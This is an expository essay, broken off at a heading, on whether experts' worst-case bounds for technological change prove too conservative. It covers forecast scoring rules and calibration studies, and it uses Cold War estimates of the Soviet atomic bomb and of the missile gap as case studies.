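# How often expert worst-case bounds on the speed of technology proved too conservative

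## What a worst-case bound claims and how to score it

A worst-case bound is a stated limit on how fast or how far something could plausibly go: the earliest date by which a rival could have a weapon, the lowest price a technology could reach, the largest share of a population that an epidemic could make ill. Governments and companies ask experts for such limits because a best guess does not tell them how early to start preparing. A bound proves too conservative when events move faster than it allowed. (Engineers often use the word the other way round, for a generous safety margin. A forecaster's conservative date is a late one.)

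US intelligence analysts gave one such bound on 1 June 1947, writing that January 1950 was the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb if Soviet work went as fast from then on as the American bomb project had. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four months before that limit (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). How bad an error this was depends on what the analysts had claimed. Taken literally, their statement ruled out an earlier bomb, so one test was enough to prove them wrong. If they had instead given a one-in-ten chance of a bomb before January 1950, the same test would have been fairly unremarkable.

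### Four claims that pass for a worst case

Taken literally, an earliest possible date gives zero probability to anything sooner. A standard way to score such a claim is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. If that probability was zero, the score is minus infinity, and the forecaster's average stays at minus infinity however many later forecasts succeed. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting contest, avoided this by cutting the score off at −10. The cutoff meant that the score was no longer "proper", so forecasters could gain by reporting something other than what they believed.

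Few experts mean zero, though, and their wording sometimes gives a clue to the number they had in mind. The CIA's July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a finished Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), observed that people who use this phrase mean very low odds, for example below 5%. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defined "remote" as 1 to 5% in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). So it seems fair to treat the 1948 date as a bound with at most a 5% chance of a faster outcome, but that interpretation rests on later conventions. Kent also had good reason to distrust such wording, because when he asked colleagues who had jointly approved the phrase "serious possibility"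 for an attack on Yugoslavia what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

A 10% bound avoids this trouble because the expert states a probability, a 10% chance that reality will be faster, cheaper or larger than the bound. Over many such bounds, about one in ten should fail, which anyone can check by counting. A single bound can also be scored. Under the quantile score that Bracher and colleagues set out, an expert whose 10% bound for some event is 2030 is penalized 1.8 points for each year the event comes before 2030 and 0.2 points for each year it comes after. Because the penalty per year is nine times larger when the event comes early, experts minimize their expected penalty by naming the date for which they really believe there is a 10% chance that the event will come sooner.

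Many surveys ask for a range instead. A 90% range leaves a 10% chance outside it, so if the expert split that chance evenly, each edge is a 5% bound. Each edge of a 75% range is likewise a 12.5% bound, so the range should fail on the fast side two and a half times as often as a 90% range. The split may not be even, because someone who writes down "2030 to 2045" may never have thought about how much probability lies beyond each end.

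The usual score for a single range, the interval score, adds a penalty for a miss to the width of the range. With lower edge *l*, upper edge *u*, outcome *y* and a stated probability α of falling outside, it is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*l* − *y*) if *y* falls below *l*,

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*y* − *u*) if *y* falls above *u*,

and just the width if *y* falls inside. Lower is better. Take an 80% range of 2030 to 2038 for an event that arrives in 2028. The width costs 8 points and the two-year miss costs 20, for a total of 28. A more cautious expert who said 2026 to 2042 would have paid only 16. Had the event come in 2033, the narrow range would have won, 8 to 16. The score therefore gives experts no reason to hide in enormous ranges, and it keeps the penalties for the two sides apart.

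Planning scenarios differ from worst-case bounds. British officials prepare for emergencies with "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Each scenario should be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation" of the risk, according to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The Cabinet Office, which produces the register, warns that the scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

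The register's probabilities are easy to misread. The UK government gives a 5 to 25% chance over five years of a pandemic like the one in its scenario, in which half the population falls ill. It gives no probability that a pandemic, once under way, makes more than half the population ill, though the guide acknowledges that the true share could be higher or lower. An observer can record whether an epidemic exceeded the scenario, but no one can tell whether epidemics do so more often than the planners expected, because the planners never said how often they expected it. The word "plausible" also lets them class any excess afterwards as one of the unlikely extremes.

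### Coverage, calibration and the side of the miss

When experts attach probabilities to their ranges, the simplest test is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) defines coverage the same way and compares it with the stated probability, so 90% ranges should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Calibration is a broader concept, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It applies to a 10% bound or a 70% chance of rain as well as to a range.

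Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow for the confidence claimed. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish it from two other forms of overconfidence: overrating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to other people. An expert can avoid both and still give ranges that are far too narrow. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, volunteers' 90% ranges contained the true value only 30 to 35% of the time.

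Coverage alone does not show which way the experts erred. A fast-side miss is an outcome that was earlier, cheaper or larger than the bound allowed, and a slow-side miss is one that was later, more expensive or smaller than the opposite bound allowed. Suppose two panels each give a hundred 90% ranges for arrival dates and each miss thirty times. The first panel misses fifteen times on each side, and the second misses twenty-eight times on the fast side and twice on the slow side. Both have 70% coverage, but the first panel needs wider ranges in both directions, while the second mostly needs earlier dates. A planner who knew only the coverage could easily apply the wrong correction.

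A bad score doesn't show that the experts reasoned badly. Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong past judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were. His argument covers questions with two possible answers, and he suggests that it extends to ranges. The score is still useful for deciding how much to widen the next bound, because that decision depends on how wrong past bounds were.

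### How much luck can explain

One miss of a 10% bound proves little, because such bounds are supposed to fail occasionally. An observer might think it equally likely that a panel's 10% bounds fail 10% of the time, as claimed, or 30% of the time. A single miss is three times as probable if the true rate is 30%, so it should raise the observer's confidence in that rate from 50% to 75%. That is reason to look at more cases, but not to conclude much. A miss is stronger evidence if the expert claimed only a 1% chance of failure, since it is then thirty times as probable under a true rate of 30% as under the claimed rate.

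The arithmetic is more informative with more cases. If twenty independent bounds each have a 10% chance of failing, the expected number of misses is 20 × 0.1 = 2. The chance of exactly *k* misses is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of twenty, times 0.1 to the power *k*, times 0.9 to the power 20 − *k*. Adding these chances up gives the middle column below. The last column gives the same sums for bounds that experts state as 10% but that fail 30% of the time.

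| Misses out of 20 | Chance if the true rate is 10% | Chance if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 39% | 1% |
| 2 or 3 | 48% | 10% |
| 4 or 5 | 12% | 31% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 58% |

If bounds fail only as often as the experts claim, a set of twenty will have six or more misses only about 1% of the time, so six misses are strong evidence that the bounds were too tight. Five or fewer misses are much weaker evidence that the bounds were sound, because experts whose bounds fail three times as often as they claim will still have five or fewer misses in about 42% of such sets.

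Bank regulators face the same problem with better data. Banks estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and supervisors count how many times they exceed it (the misses) over 250 days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows that a supervisor who rejected models after one miss would reject 91.9% of the accurate ones. Waiting for seven misses cuts that error to 1.4%, but a model that covers only 97% of days instead of 99% would then pass in 37.5% of samples. The committee concluded that no single cut-off works, so it set three zones: green for up to four misses, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more. In the amber zone, the count is consistent with both good and bad models, and the supervisor should ask the bank for more information. Twenty forecasts about technology provide far less evidence than 250 trading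 days, so many verdicts on expert panels belong in the amber zone too.

### Many experts, one event

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and experts' forecasts of the same event are not. Suppose twenty people each give 11 to 90 as their 80% range for the roll of a hundred-sided die. If the die lands on 95, all twenty miss, even though each of them is perfectly calibrated. Coverage should therefore be averaged over many rolls rather than over many people forecasting the same roll.

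Real experts differ more than the dice players do, but they read the same papers and use the same data, so they tend to err in the same direction. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much information their combined forecasts contain. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, then *n* experts provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For twenty experts and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2. So if seventeen of twenty specialists missed some outcome, that counts as roughly one observation when judging calibration. The size of the miss still matters. If the outcome was ten times the upper end of most of their ranges, bad luck is a weak explanation even for a single event.

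The answers to separate questions can also depend on the same event. In expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from specialists, analysts often begin by testing the specialists on questions whose answers the analysts already know. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that a widely used version of this test treats the questions as independent when they may not be. One panel had to estimate the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. An unforeseen worldwide surge would push all eight answers the same way, making a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test failed up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 questions were worth only about 11 to 13 independent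 ones, though these figures depend partly on modelling assumptions. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions is worth no more than about fifteen independent ones.

The same caution applies to technology. If a panel gives price bounds for 2020, 2025 and 2030, all three bounds concern the same trend, and a single breakthrough can make them all wrong.

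### Why remembered failures mislead

People retell failed forecasts more often than successful ones. Suppose experts state a thousand 10% bounds and are perfectly calibrated, so that a hundred fail. If later writers discuss half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, the literature will contain 50 failures and 45 successes, and a reader will conclude that the bounds failed more than half the time. The office that misjudged the Soviet bomb had also held, despite considerable alarm, that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury regards that judgment as vindicated, but it did not save the office, whose critics put the bomb first among their specific complaints.

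Counting only settled cases introduces another bias. A 2020 claim that a technology could not arrive before 2040 can be proved wrong in 2026, but it can't be proved right until 2040. A tally of settled cases in 2026 therefore includes bounds that failed because the technology arrived early, but omits those that may yet prove correct. The best protection against both biases is to start with a complete set, such as every range that every respondent gave in one survey, and to count unsettled cases as unsettled. No complete set exists for many famous episodes, so they can show that a certain kind of failure happens and how it came about, but not how often it happens.

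Hindsight tends to blur the details needed to score a bound, but five entries are enough to record even a single episode: the expert's exact words, the date the expert gave the bound, the probability attached, if any, the outcome, and the side of any miss. The 1947 estimate, dated 1 June, gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for one Soviet bomb and stated no probability. The Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, so the bound missed on the fast side by four months. The July 1948 estimate needs a separate record because it gave a later earliest date, mid-1950, and the same test came about ten months before that.

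## Expert ranges checked in bulk against known answers

Researchers can get a complete set of ranges by asking people about quantities whose true values can be looked up, then counting every miss. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa did this in 1969 with Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. The students gave ranges for ten quantities, such as the share of their classmates who preferred bourbon to Scotch. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that the students' 98% ranges missed the true value 46% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa gave other groups different instructions and got similar results.

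| What the students gave | Misses expected | Misses observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum" and "maximum possible" values | None, taken literally | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | No figure stated | 38% |

The students in the third group came closest to giving worst-case bounds, but nearly half of the true values fell outside the limits they had called possible. The miss rate also barely changed with the instructions. Ranges that should have missed the true value one time in 500 missed it almost as often as ranges that should have missed it one time in 50. This suggests that the wording of an extreme bound may be a poor guide to how likely it is to hold.

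The 46% figure comes from 880 ranges, but they all concern the same ten questions, so they provide much less evidence than 880 independent cases would. Lichtenstein and colleagues also warn that a researcher who uses only a few questions may happen to pick ones with surprising answers. But researchers using different questions mostly got similar results, and the review puts the usual miss rate for 98% ranges at 20 to 50%.

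Less extreme ranges did better in at least one experiment. Selvidge (1975) asked students for 80% ranges, whose two edges are 10% bounds, and the true answers fell outside them 24% of the time instead of the expected 20%. But the questions were about the students' own classmates, and Alpert and Raiffa's students had also done better on questions of that kind.

Lack of information explains only part of the problem. In a 1973 experiment by Brown, 31 people received historical data with each of 14 questions. To forecast the US consumer price index for December 1970, for example, they could see its value for every quarter from March 1962 to June 1970. Their 98% ranges still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, a range from the lowest to the highest value in the historical data would have contained the true value.

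After Alpert and Raiffa showed two groups their results and urged them to spread their extreme values, misses fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times the intended rate. In a factory simulation by Pickhardt and Wallace, players' 98% ranges missed more often for events further ahead: 7% of the time at one simulated day, 24% at two days and 32% at three.

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters' 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature missed 27% and 21% of the time, against an intended 25%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) points out that meteorologists forecast many similar events and quickly learn the outcomes. People who estimate when a new technology will arrive usually have neither advantage.

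### Professional panels and Cooke's accuracy test

Students answering quiz questions may be a poor guide to specialists working in their own field. The risk analyst Roger Cooke has spent decades collecting evidence on them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses 49 expert elicitations carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. The subjects include volcanoes, ice sheets, airport safety and antimicrobial resistance. Each panel answers 7 to 21 test questions from its own field, and the analyst may learn some of the answers only afterwards. One panel estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, and the 48 experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

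Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, explains how the scoring works. For each question, the expert names three values, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth is lower. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. An answer in either outer band is a miss for the expert's 90% range. The analyst finds the share of true answers in each band and calculates

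2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)],

where *N* is the number of questions, each *s* is an observed share and each *p* is the probability that the expert gave to that band. An empty band adds nothing. The total is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, the total approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst can therefore work out the chance that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large. Cooke calls this chance the expert's statistical accuracy. At the usual threshold, an expert fails if it is below 5%, which corresponds to a total above about 7.8.

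Some possible results for an expert who answers ten questions give a sense of how strict the test is.

| True answers in each band, lowest to highest | Misses | Total | Statistical accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 83% | Pass |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 10% | Pass |
| 0, 3, 3, 4 | 4 | 11.8 | 0.8% | Fail |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 10.6 | 1.4% | Fail |
| 0, 9, 1, 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 2.4% | Fail |

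With so few questions, experts can pass the test fairly easily even if their ranges are too narrow. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only six of the ten answers can still pass if the misses fall evenly on both sides, although a calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1% of the time. Experts who err in one direction fail more easily. An expert fails with four misses on the same side, or if nine of the ten answers fall below the expert's middle estimates, even if the ranges contain all ten answers.

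Only 140 of the 530 experts (26%) passed. If all of them had been calibrated, about 27 would have failed, but 390 (74%) did. Cooke plots how often the answers fell in each band but gives no overall coverage figure for the 90% ranges. That figure can't be worked out from the pass rate, because experts can fail through lopsided estimates as well as narrow ranges. Some of the 390 may also have been well calibrated but failed because their questions were related, a problem Calleo identified. In the worst of Calleo's simulations, related questions alone produced a failure rate nearly as high, so the 74% may overstate how many experts were badly calibrated.

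The experts differed widely, and most panels had one or two members who passed. To test whether luck or fatigue alone explained the differences, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. By chance alone, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts therefore seem to be consistently better at stating their uncertainty, which is why Cooke gives them more weight when combining a panel's answers.

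### Error bars in physics

Even physicists, who measure carefully and routinely publish their uncertainty, can understate it. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a reprint of their 1986 paper, compared older values of constants such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, for example, was off by 0.6%, three times his stated standard deviation, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

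Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one. If the stated errors had been right and had followed a normal distribution, this would have happened about 2% of the time. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, it happened 10 to 40% of the time.

The speed of light is the most quoted case. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft review from the US Climate Change Science Program, notes that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bars on the recommended value excluded today's best estimate. Successive recommendations probably relied on many of the same measurements, so the episode is closer to one miss than to 25. The bars also covered only one standard deviation, so they should exclude the true value about a third of the time anyway.

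*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a much larger study, found the same pattern in 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and tests in which several laboratories measured the same thing. Two measurements of one quantity should differ by more than twice their combined standard uncertainty in about 5% of cases. They differed by that much in 18% of cases in medicine, 16% in particle physics and 35% among the laboratories, which did not know the expected value or one another's results. Differences of more than five times the combined uncertainty should occur less than once in a million comparisons, but they occurred in 2% of the medical comparisons and 12% of those between laboratories.

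### Population, energy and fatter tails

The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter applied the same check to forecasts in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994). He compared the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 1985 with what happened in 133 countries. He also compared US government projections of energy production and use in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, with the actual figures. In both sets, large errors were far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The later energy projections were somewhat more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell far outside them about as often.

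Shlyakhter explained these errors by supposing that forecasters misjudge their own uncertainty by varying amounts. Let *x* be the error divided by the stated standard deviation, and let *t* be the number of times larger the true standard deviation is than the stated one. For any given *t*, the errors follow a normal curve that is *t* times as wide as the forecaster claimed. Because no one knows *t* in advance, the model averages over its possible values:

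p(*x*) = ∫ f(*t*) × [1 / (*t*√(2π))] × exp(−*x*² / 2*t*²) d*t*, for *t* from 1 to infinity,

f(*t*) = √(2/π) × (1/*u*) × exp(−(*t* − 1)² / 2*u*²).

The parameter *u* sets how much forecasters tend to understate their uncertainty. At *u* = 0 the model reduces to the normal distribution. Shlyakhter found that a *u* of about 1 fitted the physical measurements and about 3 fitted the population and energy projections. Hammitt and Shlyakhter calculate that the chance of an error larger than two stated standard deviations is 5% under the normal distribution, about 25% when *u* is 1 and almost 50% when *u* is 3. The same formula implies that a bound set with a normal curve to fail 10% of the time would fail about 22% of the time when *u* is 1 and just over 30% when *u* is 3.

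These figures depend on several choices. The energy forecasters published low and high cases without attaching probabilities, and Shlyakhter assumed that they meant a 68% range. If they meant a smaller probability, their record would look better. But he also left out 31 countries and more than a quarter of the energy projections because their errors were so extreme, which makes the record look better than it was. The model also assumes that no one ever overstates their uncertainty. The fat tails do have more recent support from *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke 2026), which finds that errors in a large set of experts' single-number forecasts also appear to have very fat tails.

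### Does the question format make ranges narrow?

Perhaps people know how uncertain they are but express it badly when asked for percentiles. The opposite approach is to name a value and ask for a probability, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared the two approaches in 1975, in an experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe. Among people who gave percentiles, 34% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges, compared with 5% among people who gave probabilities.

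If that result held generally, the questions would account for much of the overprecision seen in the laboratory. Smaller changes also made a difference. Selvidge's students missed 8% of the time when they gave the middle of their range before the extremes, and 16% when they gave the extremes first.

The evidence is thin, however. Each group in the 1975 comparison had only seven to nine people. The values in the questions may also have helped them, because a researcher who asks about 25 million hints at roughly where the answer lies. Pitz's study of 44 students likewise found that percentiles did worse than a method that fixed the width of the range and asked for its probability. But in Murphy and Winkler's experiments, the forecasters who gave percentiles were better calibrated. The format can't explain the results from physics, because no interviewer asked those scientists for percentiles.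 Cooke's panels did give percentiles, so some of their failures may be due to the format.

### Which side the misses fall on

Most of these studies combine misses above and below the range. Staël von Holstein's 1971 experiment, in which 28 participants forecast temperature and rainfall, reported them separately. A quarter of the outcomes fell below a point that only 7% should have fallen below, and another quarter fell above a point that 21% should have exceeded, so most of the excess was on the low side.

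The bulk evidence tells us little about whether forecasts of new technology tend to be too fast or too slow. Errors in measuring a constant such as the electron's charge can't be classed as either. Shlyakhter found that errors in energy projections were roughly symmetric after he excluded the most extreme ones, but those projections were about how much energy each sector of the US economy would produce or use. None of Cooke's 49 panels was about when a new technology would arrive or what it would cost.

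## US intelligence estimates of the Soviet atomic bomb and missiles

In the early Cold War, US intelligence agencies forecast when the Soviet Union would have new weapons and how many it would build. Their two best-known errors were in opposite directions. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb before the earliest date analysts thought possible, but twelve years later it had only a small fraction of the long-range missiles they expected.

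### How the earliest date for a Soviet bomb moved

According to Steury, CIA analysts revised their estimated date for the first Soviet atomic bomb several times between 1946 and 1949. The last column below gives the time from the Soviet test on 29 August 1949 to the first day of the month or year they named, taking mid-1950 as 1 July.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | How the analysts put it | How early the test came |
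|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | "Probable" that a bomb would come between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | "Absolute lower limit" | 4 months |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | "Almost certain" that no bomb could come sooner | 16 months |
| July 1948 to August 1949 | Mid-1950 | "Earliest possible date" | 10 months |
| July 1948 (British) | January 1951 | A forecast, not a stated limit | 16 months |

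The December 1947 claim was the worst. Under the standards that US agencies adopted much later, "almost certain" means at most a 5% chance of being wrong, and the Soviet test came well over a year before the date given. The October 1946 estimate was closer, although the analysts had very little evidence and described their ten-year forecasts as educated guesswork. Steury thinks analysts later moved the expected date back probably because they believed Western export controls were depriving the Soviet project of equipment.

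The errors look larger as a share of the time remaining. In July 1948 the analysts thought the Soviet Union needed at least two more years, but it needed less than fourteen months. On 24 August 1949, five days before the test, they again gave mid-1950 as the earliest date.

They had also named mid-1953 as the most probable date, which was three years and ten months too late. They repeated that date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion and three days before President Truman announced it, according to a National Security Archive briefing (Burr 2009). When Congress questioned the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, that October, he defended the estimate as an error of "a few months". Senator Brian McMahon then read out the 1953 date. Both had a point, because Hillenkoetter was judging the bound and McMahon the central forecast.

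### Where January 1950 came from

In June 1947 the analysts guessed that the Soviet Union had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one the United States had started in December 1942. For their worst case, they assumed that the Soviet Union could not do the rest faster than the Americans had. The United States exploded its first bomb in July 1945, a little over 31 months after starting that reactor. Counting 31 months from June 1947 gave a limit of January 1950.

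The guess was wrong, because the first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, according to Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by one of the analysts. Had the analysts known this and added the American interval, their earliest date would have been about 8 August 1949, three weeks before the test. This suggests that the American pace was about right for the Soviet project and that most of the error lay in the starting date, whereas Steury argues that American experience offered no valid timetable. The match in pace may be partly luck, however. Burr reports that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, and a rival with more help might have beaten the American pace.

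The analysts thought the Soviet project was behind mainly because they believed it was short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The United States had nearly all the known ore containing 50% or more uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 to 2%. British intelligence also based its forecast mainly on this shortage.

A State Department note of July 1949 estimated that the Soviet Union would have a total of about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957. It predicted that the mines in Saxony, in East Germany, would run out in about a year. In 1954, the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* estimated that East German mines alone had supplied 10,000 to 15,000 tons by the end of 1953. Much of the ore probably contained only 0.03 to 0.3% uranium oxide, and the CIA could explain the output only by a vast amount of hand sorting.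 Prewar surveys were a poor guide to what a government determined to build a bomb would mine. By 1946 the Soviet Union was also working deposits in the Urals for which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

They also misjudged the type of reactor. They had firm evidence that the Soviet Union was making heavy water, which some reactors need, and calculated that a bomb relying on such a reactor could not be ready before mid-1951. They had not heard even a rumour of Soviet reactor-grade graphite, the main alternative, though they did not rule it out. The plutonium for the first bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

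The American timetable also did not allow for what the Soviet Union could learn from others. The US government had published an official account of its bomb project in 1945. Soviet spies had penetrated that project, yet CIA analysts maintained until at least July 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying. The analysts knew that German specialists were making uranium at Elektrostal, near Moscow, but judged that the ore shortage cancelled out their help. Soviet scientists also knew that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known until they tested one. By 1954 the CIA judged that spying, German help and open literature had contributed substantially, alongside highly competent Soviet research.

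### The Bitterfeld calcium

The best evidence against the uranium estimates came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in East Germany. In December 1946 one of its engineers reported in Berlin that the works had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. By mid-January 1947 Western intelligence had confirmed that the Soviet Union wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to high purity. Very pure calcium can turn uranium compounds into the metal that reactors use. American companies made only three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic purposes.

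To check the report, Lowenhaupt's group and their British colleagues surveyed the non-atomic uses of calcium and found that ordinary industry did not need such quantities at such purity. A source inside the works supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. An American laboratory then tested samples and found them pure enough for atomic work.

The analysts calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their June 1947 report, they inferred that the Soviet Union was building two large plutonium reactors. But they estimated that it had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which would have lasted less than four years at 60 tons a month. They concluded that the reserves could not support such a project and that the project was going badly. They could instead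 have concluded that the reserves were larger than they thought.

Lowenhaupt calls this hubris. Steury adds that most of the analysts came from science, where they had worked with hard data, and may not have been used to relying on secret informants. The calcium and ore figures still conflicted in mid-1949. By then the Soviet calcium stockpile was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium, but the ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 tons as possible.

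Calcium shipments alone could not date the first bomb, because the Soviet Union might have been stockpiling. A change in the purity requirements was better evidence. Soviet officials sent Bitterfeld requirements based only on theory in November 1946 and replaced them with more realistic ones in February 1947. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues took this as a sign that Soviet scientists had experimented with a partial model of a reactor, when the scientists had in fact started the reactor itself.

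### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. This figure comes from Howard Stoertz's 1968 review, included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Critics of President Eisenhower used such estimates to argue that the United States was falling dangerously behind.

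From early 1960 the agencies counted launchers as well as missiles. The table shows their forecasts for mid-1961, except that the September 1961 row gives their estimate of Soviet strength at that time. The actual number in mid-1961 was four, according to a declassified history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The August 1960 forecasts are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures are from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

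| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Low end of the range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Agreed with the main estimate | About 50 |

Even the low end of the February 1960 range was 35 times the true number. The same estimate gave 250 to 350 launchers for mid-1962 and 350 to 450 for mid-1963, when the Soviet Union had 38 and 91. All three ranges were far too high. They count as slow-side misses because the Soviet build-up was slower than the ranges implied. But they amount to little more than one error, since all three relied on the agencies' assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers.

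The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, but it needed enormous launch facilities, and crews could not keep its supercooled fuel in the missile for long. US analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and continue developing a smaller missile. The force forecast for mid-1961 seems to have arrived about three years late. In October 1963, the agencies expected 205 to 235 Soviet launchers by mid-1964, according to an estimate published by the State Department.

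The forecasters knew they had little evidence. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important for them to refuse. In a June annex, CIA (1961) acknowledged that estimates of missiles relied much more on indirect evidence and insights into Soviet military thinking than estimates of other weapons did. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force intelligence had predicted 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because it thought the Soviet Union would need that many to attack its American targets. CIA analysts undermined that prediction by studying the bombers' tail numbers, which suggested that the factory made them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.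 According to Kaplan, the Air Force then essentially kept the number but applied it to missiles.

Some evidence pointed to a slower programme. A panel of missile experts that advised the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but counted only 15 by August. It dropped the idea of a crash programme but still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. In spring 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and no one had seen signs of activity on that scale. But American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and Stoertz writes that the estimators would not treat a lack of evidence of missiles as evidence that there were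 none.

Satellite photographs made that judgment possible. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, ending the flights over its territory. That August, the first successful mission of Corona, a secret US satellite programme, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Photographs from the summer of 1961 revealed two ICBM complexes and showed that many other suspected areas had none. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, had already reported that Soviet claims about the missile force were a bluff.

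By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Their new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers was still somewhat high, but their forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 included the actual figure of 91. The Air Force disagreed and predicted about 250.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

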